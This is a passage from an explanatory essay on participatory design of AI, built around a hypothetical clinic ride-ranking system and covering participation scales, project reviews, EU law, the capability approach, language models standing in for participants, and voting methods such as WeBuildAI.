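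A meeting where everyone except the patients is paid is a warning sign, but paying patients can also cause problems. In some countries, fees can reduce a person's welfare benefits. Someone who relies on the money may also hesitate to criticise the people who pay it, so the service should guarantee the fee for the panel's whole term, whatever the panel concludes. If a patients' association does much of the work, the service may need to fund its staff as well as the people who attend. One academic told Delgado and colleagues about starting a multi-year project in the hope of finding outside money later. Participants in such a project may give a year of their time and then see the project stop.

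### Whether participants can end the project

In PACT, Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to be able to end a project. One argument for this is that developers have more reason to accept smaller changes, such as a different ranking rule, if the representatives can refuse the whole system.

The argument against this is that 12 unelected patients could then deprive 1,000 others of a useful service. The health service also remains legally responsible for patients' care and cannot hand that responsibility to a panel. It could instead let the panel pause the project until the clinic's board has answered its objections in public, or put the panel's recommendation to a vote of all patients. Another option is to make the system lapse unless somebody renews it, so that those who want to keep it have to argue for it. Mushkani similarly recommends in his thesis that cities periodically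 recommission their AI systems.

An advisory panel is defensible if the service is honest that the panel only advises. Its members can still find it frustrating, as in Amsterdam, where the city piloted a model for detecting welfare fraud despite objections from a council that represented benefit recipients. If nobody can say what finding, or whose vote, would stop a project, that is a sign that any stated power to stop it isn't real.

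None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out AI. This is partly a result of how they chose the papers, each of which had to describe the design of an AI system. If participants had rejected a system at the first meeting, the project would probably not have produced such a paper. The atlas can't be used to count these rejections either, because Mushkani found an end date for only 29 of its 131 projects.

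### Ladders and other scales of authority

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban policy for the US government, published the best-known scale of participation in 1969. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs. She called the lowest two (manipulation and therapy) nonparticipation, because officials are trying to win people over or correct their attitudes. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) degrees of tokenism, because people may hear and be heard without any assurance that officials will act on what they say. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens have increasing power over the decision.

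In the clinic, sending patients a letter announcing the ranking would be informing, and surveying them about it would be consultation. Giving patients two seats on a committee of twelve, where the other ten members could outvote them, would be placation. Giving patients and managers half the seats each, and requiring both groups to agree before adopting a rule, would be partnership.

The ladder measures only who has power. The political scientist Archon Fung separates three dimensions of participation: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have. Suppose the health service holds an open meeting where anyone can speak for two minutes, and also assembles a randomly selected panel that studies the question for three weekends. If both can only advise, Arnstein would put them on the same rung. But they differ on Fung's other two dimensions, which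 affect how good the advice is and whose interests it reflects.

Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, including participatory design, action research and theories of voting, to build a scheme for describing participation in AI. It covers why a project needs participation, what is open to decision, who is involved and what form their involvement takes. Each of these falls along a range of four modes.

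| Mode | What participants do | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences for others to interpret | Patients rank four possible grounds for priority |
| Include | Discuss options that the organisers drew up | A panel debates two ranking rules and recommends one |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Patients and developers write several rules together, and the service picks one |
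| Own | Control the process as well as its outcome | Patients set the agenda, choose the developers and adopt or reject the rule |

A project can use different modes for different decisions. Patients might fully control the wording of text messages but only be consulted about the ranking. Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. That seems right, since patients may not want to hire developers, and a group that owns a system can treat outsiders badly. But an organisation should not describe a survey in words that suggest ownership.

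Whether participants have power depends on what the organisers must do with their answer, and the name of a method reveals little about that. Groves and colleagues placed the methods their interviewees mentioned on Arnstein's ladder, with citizens' juries under citizen power and co-design under tokenism. Yet a company can ignore a jury's verdict, and a co-design team can have the final say over a product. Part of the definition of consultation in *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation* (Berditchevskaia, Malliaraki and Peach, 2021) is that the input may not affect the design at all.

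### What reviews of past projects found

Delgado and colleagues applied their scheme to papers from computing research libraries and leading AI conferences. Two of them coded all 80 papers and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that most of the projects only consulted people:

- All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose.
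- Eight gave participants input into the model itself, such as its features, its objective or the score at which it classifies someone as high-risk.
- In 68 projects, organisers collected preferences or values through methods such as interviews, surveys and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once.
- Three involved community members throughout the project.

This evidence covers academic papers published by 2023, and practice may have changed since. The papers may also omit some of the influence participants had. Still, the interviews support the general picture. Interviewees said they had wanted to give participants more power, but that deadlines, funding and managers' targets had prevented it.

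Magana Arango and Shilton's 2025 review, *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, covers a more varied group of projects. They searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish, because many organisations outside universities never publish papers. They stopped at 95 projects, when further ones no longer added a new region, theory, method or form of participation. Working groups and workshops were the most common methods (14%), followed by interviews (12%). Only 57 projects described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to match them to stages of AI development.

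This review gives a better sense of what participants can do. Stakeholders have gathered training data, scored the features a model should weigh, and chosen between finished models. Some of the most concrete examples came from non-governmental organisations. But Magana Arango and Shilton did not code how much authority participants had, and a workshop could belong to any of the four modes, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that most projects only consult.

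Mushkani's 2026 atlas includes the 95 projects and others, so it is not an independent check on them. He recorded the stages at which each project documents participation, often more than one. The most common was problem formulation (85 of 131 projects), followed by governance (72), evaluation (57), data collection (37), deployment (33) and design (24). Participation was rare in model training (16) and model development (9).

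Mushkani's atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excludes much of the consultation that Delgado and colleagues counted. Its largest categories are community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), while only six are public consultations. The difference between the atlas's 85 projects and the eight in Delgado and colleagues' review that involved people in setting a system's purpose therefore does not show that participants gained a great deal of power in three years.

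We also can't infer from the atlas how common participation is at each stage of AI projects generally. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and North America and Europe account for half the entries. Public registers and funders' reports make some projects easier to find than others. He had to judge what counted, and marked 24 entries as candidates for further review. The figures for model building could be low partly because companies rarely publish how they train models. But Delgado and colleagues, using mostly different material, also found that participants seldom influence the model.

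 It is therefore reasonable to think that the gap is real, even if nobody can say how large it is.

### The criticism of token participation

Sloane and colleagues use "participation-washing" to mean using participation to make a project look fair. They distinguish participation as work, consultation and justice. People who label images or correct a map application are doing work, often without knowing it or being able to refuse. Consultation is short, and organisers may ignore the result. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues think is very hard for a company that has to make money from the system.

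They also argue that participation fits badly with how technology companies grow. Suppose the clinic's patients spend a year improving the ranking model, and the vendor then sells it to 40 other clinics as "designed with patients". The patients at those clinics had no part in designing it. One of the clinics may be in a rural area with no buses, where the rule makes no sense. Repeating the process at all 40 clinics would be fairer but would remove much of the profit from reselling the same product.

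Groves and colleagues heard similar worries when they interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners mostly liked the idea of participation, but said it was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it and their employers did not reward it. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Some feared exploiting marginalised people. Companies also had little reason to publish their work on participation. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal and gave participants no power to make decisions.

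Twelve interviews are too few to establish what a whole industry does, and three interviewees did not allow quotation. But the researchers had mostly recruited people already interested in participation. If even they could describe few examples at their own companies, there were probably not many.

Some practitioners reply that limited participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, and that this still brought a project closer to what people needed. This is a good defence of a modest consultation if the organisers are open about its limits, since two hours with patients may be enough to discover that the car cannot carry a wheelchair. The argument is poor if the service then cites the consultation as proof that patients agreed to the ranking, or uses it to avoid giving them a vote.

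The same practitioner said that full participation would mean having participants in the office for every decision, which would leave them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man. Shareholders can remove a company's directors without attending every meeting. Patients could likewise leave most technical choices to developers and keep control of the ranking rule and the decision to launch.

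A more hopeful reply is that participation can be worthwhile if people are clear about its purpose. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) ask what participation is, whom it should serve and how it relates to existing mechanisms. Their case studies include work on language technology for African languages and te reo Māori. They see that such projects can advance justice, but that a community may also help build a product that later harms it. To protect itself, the community could keep its rights over the data, which would let it refuse later uses and give it some control when a company wants to sell the system elsewhere.

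Later evidence weakens the criticism somewhat. The 39 community-led projects in the atlas show that participation can be more than token, but not that it usually is. Commercial labs are harder to assess. Magana Arango and Shilton include STELA, a 2024 project in which researchers held discussions with communities to learn what norms they wanted language models to follow. Groves and colleagues' interviewees had found it difficult to consult people about a general-purpose model. STELA offers one way to do so, but it does not oblige companies to adopt the values people express.

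A project can best answer this criticism with records. Mushkani suggests documenting the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they could influence and how their input reached those decisions. If the clinic's panel objected to a rule and the service cannot say what happened to the objection, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the panel had no real influence.

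### What obliges an organisation to consult

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require organisations to consult affected people when they assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to carry out this assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must cover the groups a system is likely to affect, the risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Consultation appears only in recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says organisations could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. A recital can guide how courts read a law, but it does not create a duty by itself.

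In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act without adding a duty to consult. The changes to Article 27 let organisations refer to a data protection assessment they have already done, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the work. The amendment also postponed the duty to carry out the Article 27 assessment until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use before that date, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply only if their design changes significantly. If those systems are intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

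If the health service were a public body in the EU, its ranking model might well count as high-risk, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services. The service would then have to document that patients who use wheelchairs could lose out, but it would not have to consult them.

EU data protection law goes slightly further. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that must assess a risky use of personal data has to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate", which leaves it considerable room to decide against consulting them. It does not have to follow the views it collects, so this is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

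Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to do more to encourage participation, and two suggested learning from how patients are involved in the US approval process for medical devices. One warned that companies would look for ways around any rule. Sloane and colleagues describe a similar problem in city planning, where workshops required for planning permission can become a performance whose results the experts ignore. A law could reduce this risk by requiring organisations to publish the objections they received and their reasons for rejecting them, though it would not give anyone a veto.

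Without a strong legal duty, public engagement depends heavily on conditions inside an organisation. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists who had worked on public engagement by UK central government. She first asked them to complete a hypothetical story to help them speak more freely. Most described a culture in which officials feared exposing their work to the public and the media. They thought engagement was more likely when senior leaders supported and funded it, and when colleagues could see what it added. They also saw the government's enthusiasm for AI as an opportunity, because well-designed engagement on AI might persuade the civil service to engage the public more widely.

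The study is small and concentrates on education and justice, so other departments may differ. Its recommendations include independent evaluations of which methods work. These would give cautious officials stronger evidence than a general assurance that engagement is worth the money.

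## Finding out which capabilities people have reason to value

Suppose the health service has recruited 12 patients, agreed to pay them and promised that they can set the project's goals. At the first meeting, a facilitator asks what would help them get to the clinic. One man wants a faster car, a woman wants the driver to drop her at the corner rather than at the entrance, and someone else wants a text message the night before. These answers are useful, but they describe resources and service features, and the panel needs to know which capabilities those would serve.

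The facilitator can find out which capabilities people have reason to value by asking what each request would allow them to do. The warehouse worker wants a faster car so that he can see a doctor without losing wages. The woman wants to arrive unnoticed because the health service's cars have its name painted on the doors and she doesn't want her neighbours to know she is ill. The developers' goal of fewer missed appointments included neither aim.

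Her request resembles a capability that Sen often discusses, the ability to appear in public without shame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people may generally value this ability, but what they need for it depends on local customs, such as what counts as acceptable clothing. This patient may need only an unmarked car to have that ability.

### Asking why people do what they do

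The participatory procedure that Sabina Alkire used in Pakistan has two stages and adapts a method from the philosopher John Finnis. Philosophers carry out the first stage once. They ask why they and other people do what they do, and keep asking until they reach a reason that needs no further justification. For example, a patient might take the bus to see a doctor, see the doctor to breathe more easily, and want to breathe more easily so that she can sing in her choir. Asked why she sings, she may say only that singing is worth doing. Money rarely ends this chain of reasons, because people usually want it for something else.

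Alkire arrives at seven dimensions of value, none of which ranks above the others: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness (roughly, thinking and choosing well about one's own life) and religion.

The second stage happens locally, each time a project needs it. A group meets with a facilitator to discuss what its members need and what they would like to do about it. They decide what each dimension means in their own lives and how much it matters. The facilitator uses the dimensions as prompts so that the group doesn't overlook an important part of life. A panel about hospital transport would probably talk about health without prompting. But the woman might not mention her neighbours until the facilitator asks about other people, and the group might not mention that the clinic's only free appointments clash with Friday prayers until the facilitator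 asks about religion.

Other philosophers would choose different dimensions. Nussbaum's list, for example, includes relations with other species but has no separate entry for religion. This matters less if the dimensions are only prompts, since the group can ignore one or add another. A more practical risk is that a facilitator with seven headings on a flipchart will feel obliged to fill them all, and that patients will suggest entries out of politeness.

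### What people valued in Pakistan

In *Culture, Poverty, and External Intervention*, Alkire (2004) describes an exercise in Pari Hari, a desert community in Pakistan without electricity or sanitation. A non-governmental organisation had helped residents bore a well, start a girls' school, and set up a men's group and a women's group. Both groups considered what had changed, for better or worse. The women named six benefits, then compared them and agreed on a ranking.

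| Benefit, in the order the women named it | Importance they gave it |
|---|---|
| Their daughters' education | Less important |
| Savings | Very important |
| Better health and knowledge of health care | Most important |
| Unity among the women | Very important |
| Helping others in the village | Very important |
| Learning about their faith, including how women pray | Most important |

When they ranked the benefits, the one they had named first came last, and the one they had named last tied for first. An interviewer who recorded only their first answer would have been badly misled. An evaluator looking only for reductions in poverty would have counted health, savings and schooling but missed the other half of the list.

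Alkire suggests several possible explanations for this one village's ranking. The school may have been poor, the organiser may have been charismatic and religious, the facilitator may have asked leading questions, or one woman may have dominated. However, she reports a similar pattern in other Pakistani communities, with different facilitators, projects and ranking methods. People valued both material and social or cultural benefits, although the particular benefits varied a great deal. That variation is a good reason to ask each community rather than reuse the ranking from Pari Hari. Alkire also cites *Voices of the Poor*, a study led by Deepa Narayan and covering about 60,000 people, in which poor people's ideas of well-being ranged from food and health to self-respect and peace of mind.

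Alkire (2005), in *Why the Capability Approach?*, quotes graduates of an adult literacy course in Lahore. One said that women think of themselves as flower buds that cannot understand with their own eyes, but "we are not buds, we are mountains". Alkire takes her to be describing the functioning of trusting one's own judgement. Another graduate learned from a lesson on the word "food" that cheap carrots and chickpeas could be as healthy as expensive foods. The women also valued the friendships they had made. An evaluation based on reading levels and income would have missed most of this.

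In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), Alkire used both economic cost-benefit analysis and capability analysis to assess three projects that Oxfam supported in Pakistan: goat-rearing, women's literacy and rose cultivation. According to Robeyns's summary, the literacy project hardly raised women's earnings, partly because there was little paid work for them. A funder who considered only the economic returns would have had little reason to support it, although it changed how some students saw themselves.

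A project can also raise incomes without bringing other gains. The research organisations J-PAL and Innovations for Poverty Action describe a later trial in Pakistan, separate from Alkire's work. Very poor households received training, other support and an asset worth 15,000 rupees, and more than half chose goats. Their livestock revenue rose by 62% on average. But participants did not report feeling significantly happier or healthier than the comparison group, and the women made no significant, lasting gains in empowerment. The researchers chose these outcomes, so the trial cannot show which of them the households cared about, and some families may have wanted the income above all. Still, a funder could not have assumed from the rise in revenue that the other outcomes had improved too.

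### Turning answers into a list that others can check

Alkire separates three questions: what people value, which of those things a project should try to expand, and which changes its evaluators should look for. The clinic's patients may value singing in a choir without expecting a ride service to help with it. The evaluators may need to look beyond the project's goals, because the service could damage something it wasn't meant to improve.

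Robeyns proposed five criteria for a defensible list of capabilities, originally for research on gender inequality. She thinks researchers should draw up different lists for different purposes. In the clinic, her criteria would work roughly as follows:

- **Explicit formulation.** The panel writes each item down in a form that people can dispute. "Dignity" is hard to argue about, but "getting to the clinic without the neighbours finding out" is not.
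- **Methodological justification.** The panel explains how it made the list, including who attended and which prompts the facilitator used.
- **Sensitivity to context.** The items are as abstract or as specific as their use requires. A constitution can refer to bodily health, but a developer needs to know about the ramp.
- **Different levels of generality.** The panel first lists what matters without worrying about money or data, and then makes a second list that the service could act on now.
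- **Exhaustion and non-reduction.** The list includes everything important, and no item is just part of another, although items may overlap. Keeping one's wages belongs on the list separately from seeing a doctor.

The fourth criterion protects against a mistake that Alkire describes. In the 1970s, advocates of the "basic needs" approach to development cared about human flourishing in much the way Sen does. But programmes run by the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and others concentrated on supplying goods for purposes such as health, education and shelter, because these were relatively cheap and easy to measure. Some World Bank documents later used "capabilities" to mean only health and education. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the service kept only the practical list. Wages might disappear from it because the patient database has no column for them, and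 a year later nobody would know that patients had raised them.

Robeyns's criteria make a list of capabilities easier to criticise, but they do not guarantee that the right people made it. A team of consultants could satisfy most of them without meeting a patient, as long as they were open about their method.

Byskov's 14 or more methods differ in where the list comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his four families:

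- Ad hoc methods rely on pragmatic considerations, such as which data already exist.
- Foundational methods start from an ultimate value or principle, such as human dignity.
- Procedural methods use surveys, deliberation or other exercises whose results are open at the start.
- Mixed methods combine foundational and procedural methods, or several of either kind.

Some researchers have taken the foundational approach to AI. Bondi and colleagues note that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh used Nussbaum's list to think about AI that replaces human care, without asking patients which capabilities they wanted. In Alkire's mixed procedure, philosophers supply the dimensions and participants supply the content. This seems the best choice for the clinic, because nobody could deduce the painted car doors from a theory of dignity, and a panel without prompts might spend the whole evening on a single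 topic, such as bus timetables.

### Panels, diagrams and probes

A group discussion favours people who are comfortable speaking in one, and it produces a transcript, which may not be what the designers need. Three other techniques involve participants in different ways and give designers different material.

Diverse Voices is a method from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab for improving a policy document before publication. Lassana Magassa, Meg Young and Batya Friedman describe it in a 2017 guide. The organisers identify groups that the draft may have overlooked and convene a short panel from each. For a paper on driverless cars, the groups included people who did not drive, young people and people with extremely low incomes. Panellists need no technical training, since the organisers want their experience. They discuss the draft and point out errors and omissions, and its authors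 receive a summary. At the clinic, wheelchair users might notice that a promise of "door-to-door" transport depends on there being no steps at either door. The method is fairly quick, but it requires an existing draft, and the authors decide what to change.

Community-based system dynamics can start earlier. Donald Martin, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed it for machine learning in a 2020 paper on participatory problem formulation. Participants draw a diagram of what they think causes a problem. They join two factors with an arrow and mark it with a plus if the factors rise and fall together, or a minus if one rises as the other falls. The clinic's patients might draw this loop:

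missed appointments → (+) poor health → (+) appointments needed → (+) pay at risk → (+) missed appointments

A loop reinforces itself if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, so in this one a missed appointment tends to lead to more missed appointments. The diagram gives designers a theory of the problem that they can test. If this one is right, offering a ride would leave the link between appointments and pay in place, while an evening clinic would break it. Facilitators can also add numbers to turn a diagram into a simulation. However, the arrows record what people believe, and some concerns, such as embarrassment, are hard to draw as a quantity that rises and falls.

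Cultural probes are packets of small tasks that people do alone. The designers Bill Gaver, Tony Dunne and Elena Pacenti introduced them in 1999, in a project with older people in Norway, the Netherlands and Italy. Their packets contained postcards with questions, maps to mark and a disposable camera, and people posted the items back when they were ready. The designers used the responses for inspiration, not as data about a population. A probe for the clinic could include a map of the surrounding streets and stickers for places where people feel uncomfortable. The woman who wants to arrive unnoticed could put a sticker on the bench opposite the entrance without explaining herself to eleven other patients. Somebody would still have to ask her what the sticker means, preferably in private, because it could mean many things.

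### When people expect too little

The women of Pari Hari ranked their daughters' education below every other benefit. Alkire points out that the school had not yet brought any visible advantage. The women mostly valued what the girls brought home from it, such as lessons in courtesy, cleanliness and prayer. They had never been to the nearest market town, so they may have had little idea of what an educated daughter could do, and their low ranking of education could be an adaptive preference. They may also have correctly judged that the school was poor, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

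A facilitator could investigate without correcting the women. She could ask what they would want for their daughters if schooling led to paid work, or invite graduates of a course like the one in Lahore to describe what it had done for them. Then she could ask the women to rank the benefits again. If she recorded both rankings and the reasons for any change, others could check whether she had pushed the women towards an answer. If the ranking stayed the same, she would accept it.

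The same approach would help with the clinic's patient who thinks of herself as someone who doesn't go out. The facilitator could ask whether she used to go out and what changed, or what she would want for a friend in her position. If she wanted much more for the friend than for herself, that would be a reason to keep talking, though not proof that her preference is mistaken. It would be best to ask her when no relative or carer is in the room.

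Alkire argues that outsiders also owe people information. Under what she calls informed participation, the people affected should know, as far as possible, which alternatives are open to them, how likely each is to succeed and what they might lose. For example, if the clinic could avoid painted doors only by hiring private cars, at $25 a ride instead of $20, its weekly budget of $2,000 would pay for 80 rides instead of 100. Patients should know this before they decide how much arriving unnoticed matters.

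She also wants outsiders to use their power to stop the loudest or most powerful local people from deciding for everyone. This could lead outsiders to overrule the community, but a facilitator can hold separate meetings for men and women, as in Pari Hari, or ask the quieter members to speak first, and still leave the decision to the group.

### Who chooses the question

Even a careful facilitator usually works for someone who has already defined the problem. Martinez-Vargas (2022) argues in *Democratising Participatory Research* that participatory researchers can reproduce the colonial logics they condemn. They often rely on Western theories of participation, even in societies with quite different ideas about knowledge and the good life. They may also press a community to change in ways that fit their own assumptions. Participants then have a say only within limits that others have set.

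Her alternative, Democratic Capabilities Research, has five open-ended principles. The group itself chooses an injustice to investigate, and the facilitator supports its work without setting its agenda. The group takes local, indigenous, spiritual and intuitive knowledge seriously alongside scientific knowledge. People whom universities normally exclude from producing knowledge become its creators. Martinez-Vargas also wants researchers to consider both any tangible results and whether the process itself expanded freedoms that participants value.

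Her argument challenges Alkire's procedure, in which philosophers settle the seven dimensions before any villagers take part. It challenges the clinic's approach even more strongly, because the health service had already decided that the problem was transport. Patients may think the real injustice is that the service closed a branch in their part of town, and a discussion of rides, however good, would keep that off the agenda. The same thing can happen when an AI company from a rich country asks a community in a poor one how to adapt a product the company has already built.

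However, starting from injustice also frames the problem. Some patients may just want a better bus and may not think anyone has wronged them. Martinez-Vargas accepts that her principles are incomplete and that groups will need to adapt them. She also quotes the philosopher Krushil Watene, who thinks Sen's theory is open to Māori values but cannot fully appreciate those that are not grounded in human freedom. If Watene is right, even "What would you like to be able to do?" is not a neutral question. A facilitator could also ask what people feel responsible for and what they want to protect. Above all, participants need to be able to replace the facilitator's question with their own.

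### What surveys and records can add

Twelve patients may not know what worries the other 988. A survey could reach all of them, and its anonymity would help with sensitive subjects. For example, a patient might tick a box saying she is afraid of being seen, even if she would never say so in a meeting.

If the developers wrote the survey before talking to anyone, though, they would probably ask about waiting times and the comfort of the cars. If they wrote it with the panel, they could ask how many patients lose pay or worry about being seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes researchers who skip the discussion, run a broad survey and use a statistical technique such as factor analysis to select the dimensions. Factor analysis groups answers that tend to vary together. It might show that patients who worry about lateness also worry about pay, but it cannot identify a concern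 the survey left out or establish whether a concern is important.

Like the attendance count, behavioural records show what people did but often not why. Suppose a patient has turned down four free rides and come by bus each time. She may like the bus, or she may be avoiding the painted car. The records can still correct faulty memories and help the service find people to talk to. If 30 patients have refused every ride, the facilitator should call some of them.

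### Language models as stand-ins for patients

A language model can answer questions in the role of a patient at almost no cost, and the service doesn't have to arrange childcare. One of Sen's arguments may seem to support using a model this way. As Alkire explains, Sen thinks a decision can increase people's freedom even if they did not control it. A ban on smoking at work gives people the clean air they would have chosen, even if nobody asked them. In the same way, a model that correctly predicted patients' choices might help the service expand their capabilities, even though it would give them no say. How much it could help depends on how accurate the predictions are.

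Joon Sung Park and colleagues obtained some of the most encouraging results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts and had it answer a long social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves (69/81 ≈ 0.85). However, the researchers still had to interview everyone first.

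A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies, with plans published in advance. They used detailed information about each member of a US panel to build a "twin" of that person, then compared the twins' answers with the members' own. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simple personas based only on demographic facts. The detailed information raised the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones, but only to about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people.

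Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often agree. If 90 out of 100 patients want evening appointments, a model that answers "yes" for everyone is 90% accurate, yet it identifies none of the ten who disagree, and those are often the people a participatory project needs to hear from. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, which is worrying for projects meant to help people who are poor or easily overlooked.

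In a 2025 paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested four models on 16 demographic identities and ran studies with 3,200 people. They compared the models' answers with answers from people who had each identity and from outsiders who imagined having it. The models' answers varied less than real people's, and were often closer to the outsiders' than to those of people with the identity. One likely reason is that text about a group often comes from people outside it, and authors seldom state their own identity. A model playing a wheelchair user may therefore give an able-bodied person's idea of what wheelchair users want.

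Models have improved a great deal since these experiments and may now predict people's answers better. But all three experiments mainly tested whether models could reproduce answers to questions researchers had already written, which is a different task from discovering an unexpected capability. A good model might well suggest lost wages and privacy, since both are familiar reasons for missing medical care. It could also suggest 50 other reasons, and the health service would have to ask patients which ones apply in this town.

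That makes a model useful before the first meeting. The facilitator could ask it for obstacles that patients might face, turn the best suggestions into prompts, and test her questions on it for confusing wording. She should keep its suggestions separate from what patients tell her. Afterwards she could count the patients' concerns it had missed, which would give the service some evidence about how far to trust it next time.

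## Setting system goals when participants disagree

Developers have to turn each capability on the patients' list into something the software can calculate, because a ranking model can't follow an instruction such as "let people keep their wages". They usually write it as an objective, a constraint or a rule. An objective is a quantity for the system to increase, such as the number of patients who can see a doctor without losing pay. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution has to meet, such as providing any patient who uses a wheelchair with a vehicle that can carry it. A rule determines what the system does in a particular kind of case, such as sending an unmarked car when a patient asks for one.

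An objective allows one patient's gain to make up for another's loss, whereas a constraint forbids such trade-offs. So patients who agree on every item on the list may still disagree about which items should be constraints and how much of one capability to give up for another.

### Ranking only where all the weights agree

Suppose the panel wants an objective that combines two capabilities, attending appointments and keeping a job during treatment. The developers offer three designs. Design A spends all the money on daytime rides, B moves some rides to the early morning, and C moves some to an evening session. The developers estimate the benefits in points, with one point for every ten patients who gain a capability.

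Four patients then value a point of job-keeping at 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 of a point of attendance. A patient who gives job-keeping a weight of *w* values a design at attendance + *w* × job-keeping.

| Design | Attendance | Job-keeping | Value at 1/5 | Value at 1/4 | Value at 1/3 | Value at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.67 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 | 8.67 | 10 |

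Sen ranks one option above another only if it comes out ahead at all the weights people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four people who disagree about how much literacy matters relative to health, but who all give it at most half the weight of health. They can therefore agree that one unit of literacy and two of health is better than two of literacy and one of health.

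In the clinic, A beats B at every weight. C also beats B, because it offers more of both capabilities. But the panel cannot rank A and C, because the order depends on the weight. They tie at a weight of 1/3, the two patients with lower weights prefer A, and the patient with the highest weight prefers C. The panel can drop B without agreeing on a weight and spend its time discussing A and C.

If the developers averaged the weights instead, they would hide the panel's disagreement and let a small change in one person's number decide the result. The average is about 0.32, just under 1/3, so A would win. If the last patient had said 3/5 instead of 1/2, the average would have been about 0.35 and C would have won. A discussion could reveal that two patients gave job-keeping a low weight because they didn't know how many others were losing pay, or it could produce a fourth design that everyone prefers.

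The method's result depends on who is on the panel. If a fifth patient valued the two capabilities equally, B would be worth 11 to her and A only 10, so the panel could no longer rank A above B. The more varied the panel, the fewer pairs it can rank. The clinic has to open on Monday even if discussion does not settle the choice between A and C, so the panel should agree beforehand on a way to decide, such as a vote.

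### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can fail to produce a ranking too. Suppose three patients rank rides, evening appointments and home visits as follows:

- The first prefers rides, then evenings, then home visits.
- The second prefers evenings, then home visits, then rides.
- The third prefers home visits, then rides, then evenings.

Two of the three participants prefer rides to evenings, two prefer evenings to home visits, and two prefer home visits to rides. Whichever option the clinic picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

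The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
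- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible pattern of disagreement. It does not show that groups cannot make rational choices, because many patterns cause no trouble. For example, if the options differ only in cost, and each patient has a favourite cost and likes options less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycles. Discussion may help by getting people to see a problem along the same scale, though it can also reveal new dimensions of disagreement.

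Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone and have to rank every pair of options. The four patients gave more than rankings, since their weights show how much attendance each would trade for job-keeping. A method that ranks one option above another only when everybody agrees satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions, but it leaves some pairs unranked. If the clinic needs a complete ranking from votes, it must choose which condition to break.

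### Models that voted on food donations

From 2017 to 2019, researchers used voting to design an allocation system for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen had food about to expire, a dispatcher at the nonprofit chose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drove it there. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saved volunteers time, but donors were often in wealthier areas.

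Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how 23 participants (staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations) worked on this trade-off over a year:

1. **Choosing factors.** The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews with people involved in the service. They included travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation.
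2. **Comparing pairs.** Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. From these answers, an algorithm estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. **Writing rules.** Participants who wanted to refine their models assigned points to the factors directly. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons, because their views had developed.
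4. **Choosing a model.** The 15 people who completed every session compared their two models, including cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the model trained on their comparisons and five chose the rules they had written.
5. **Voting.** For each new donation, each participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. The software combined the rankings with a method called the Borda count.

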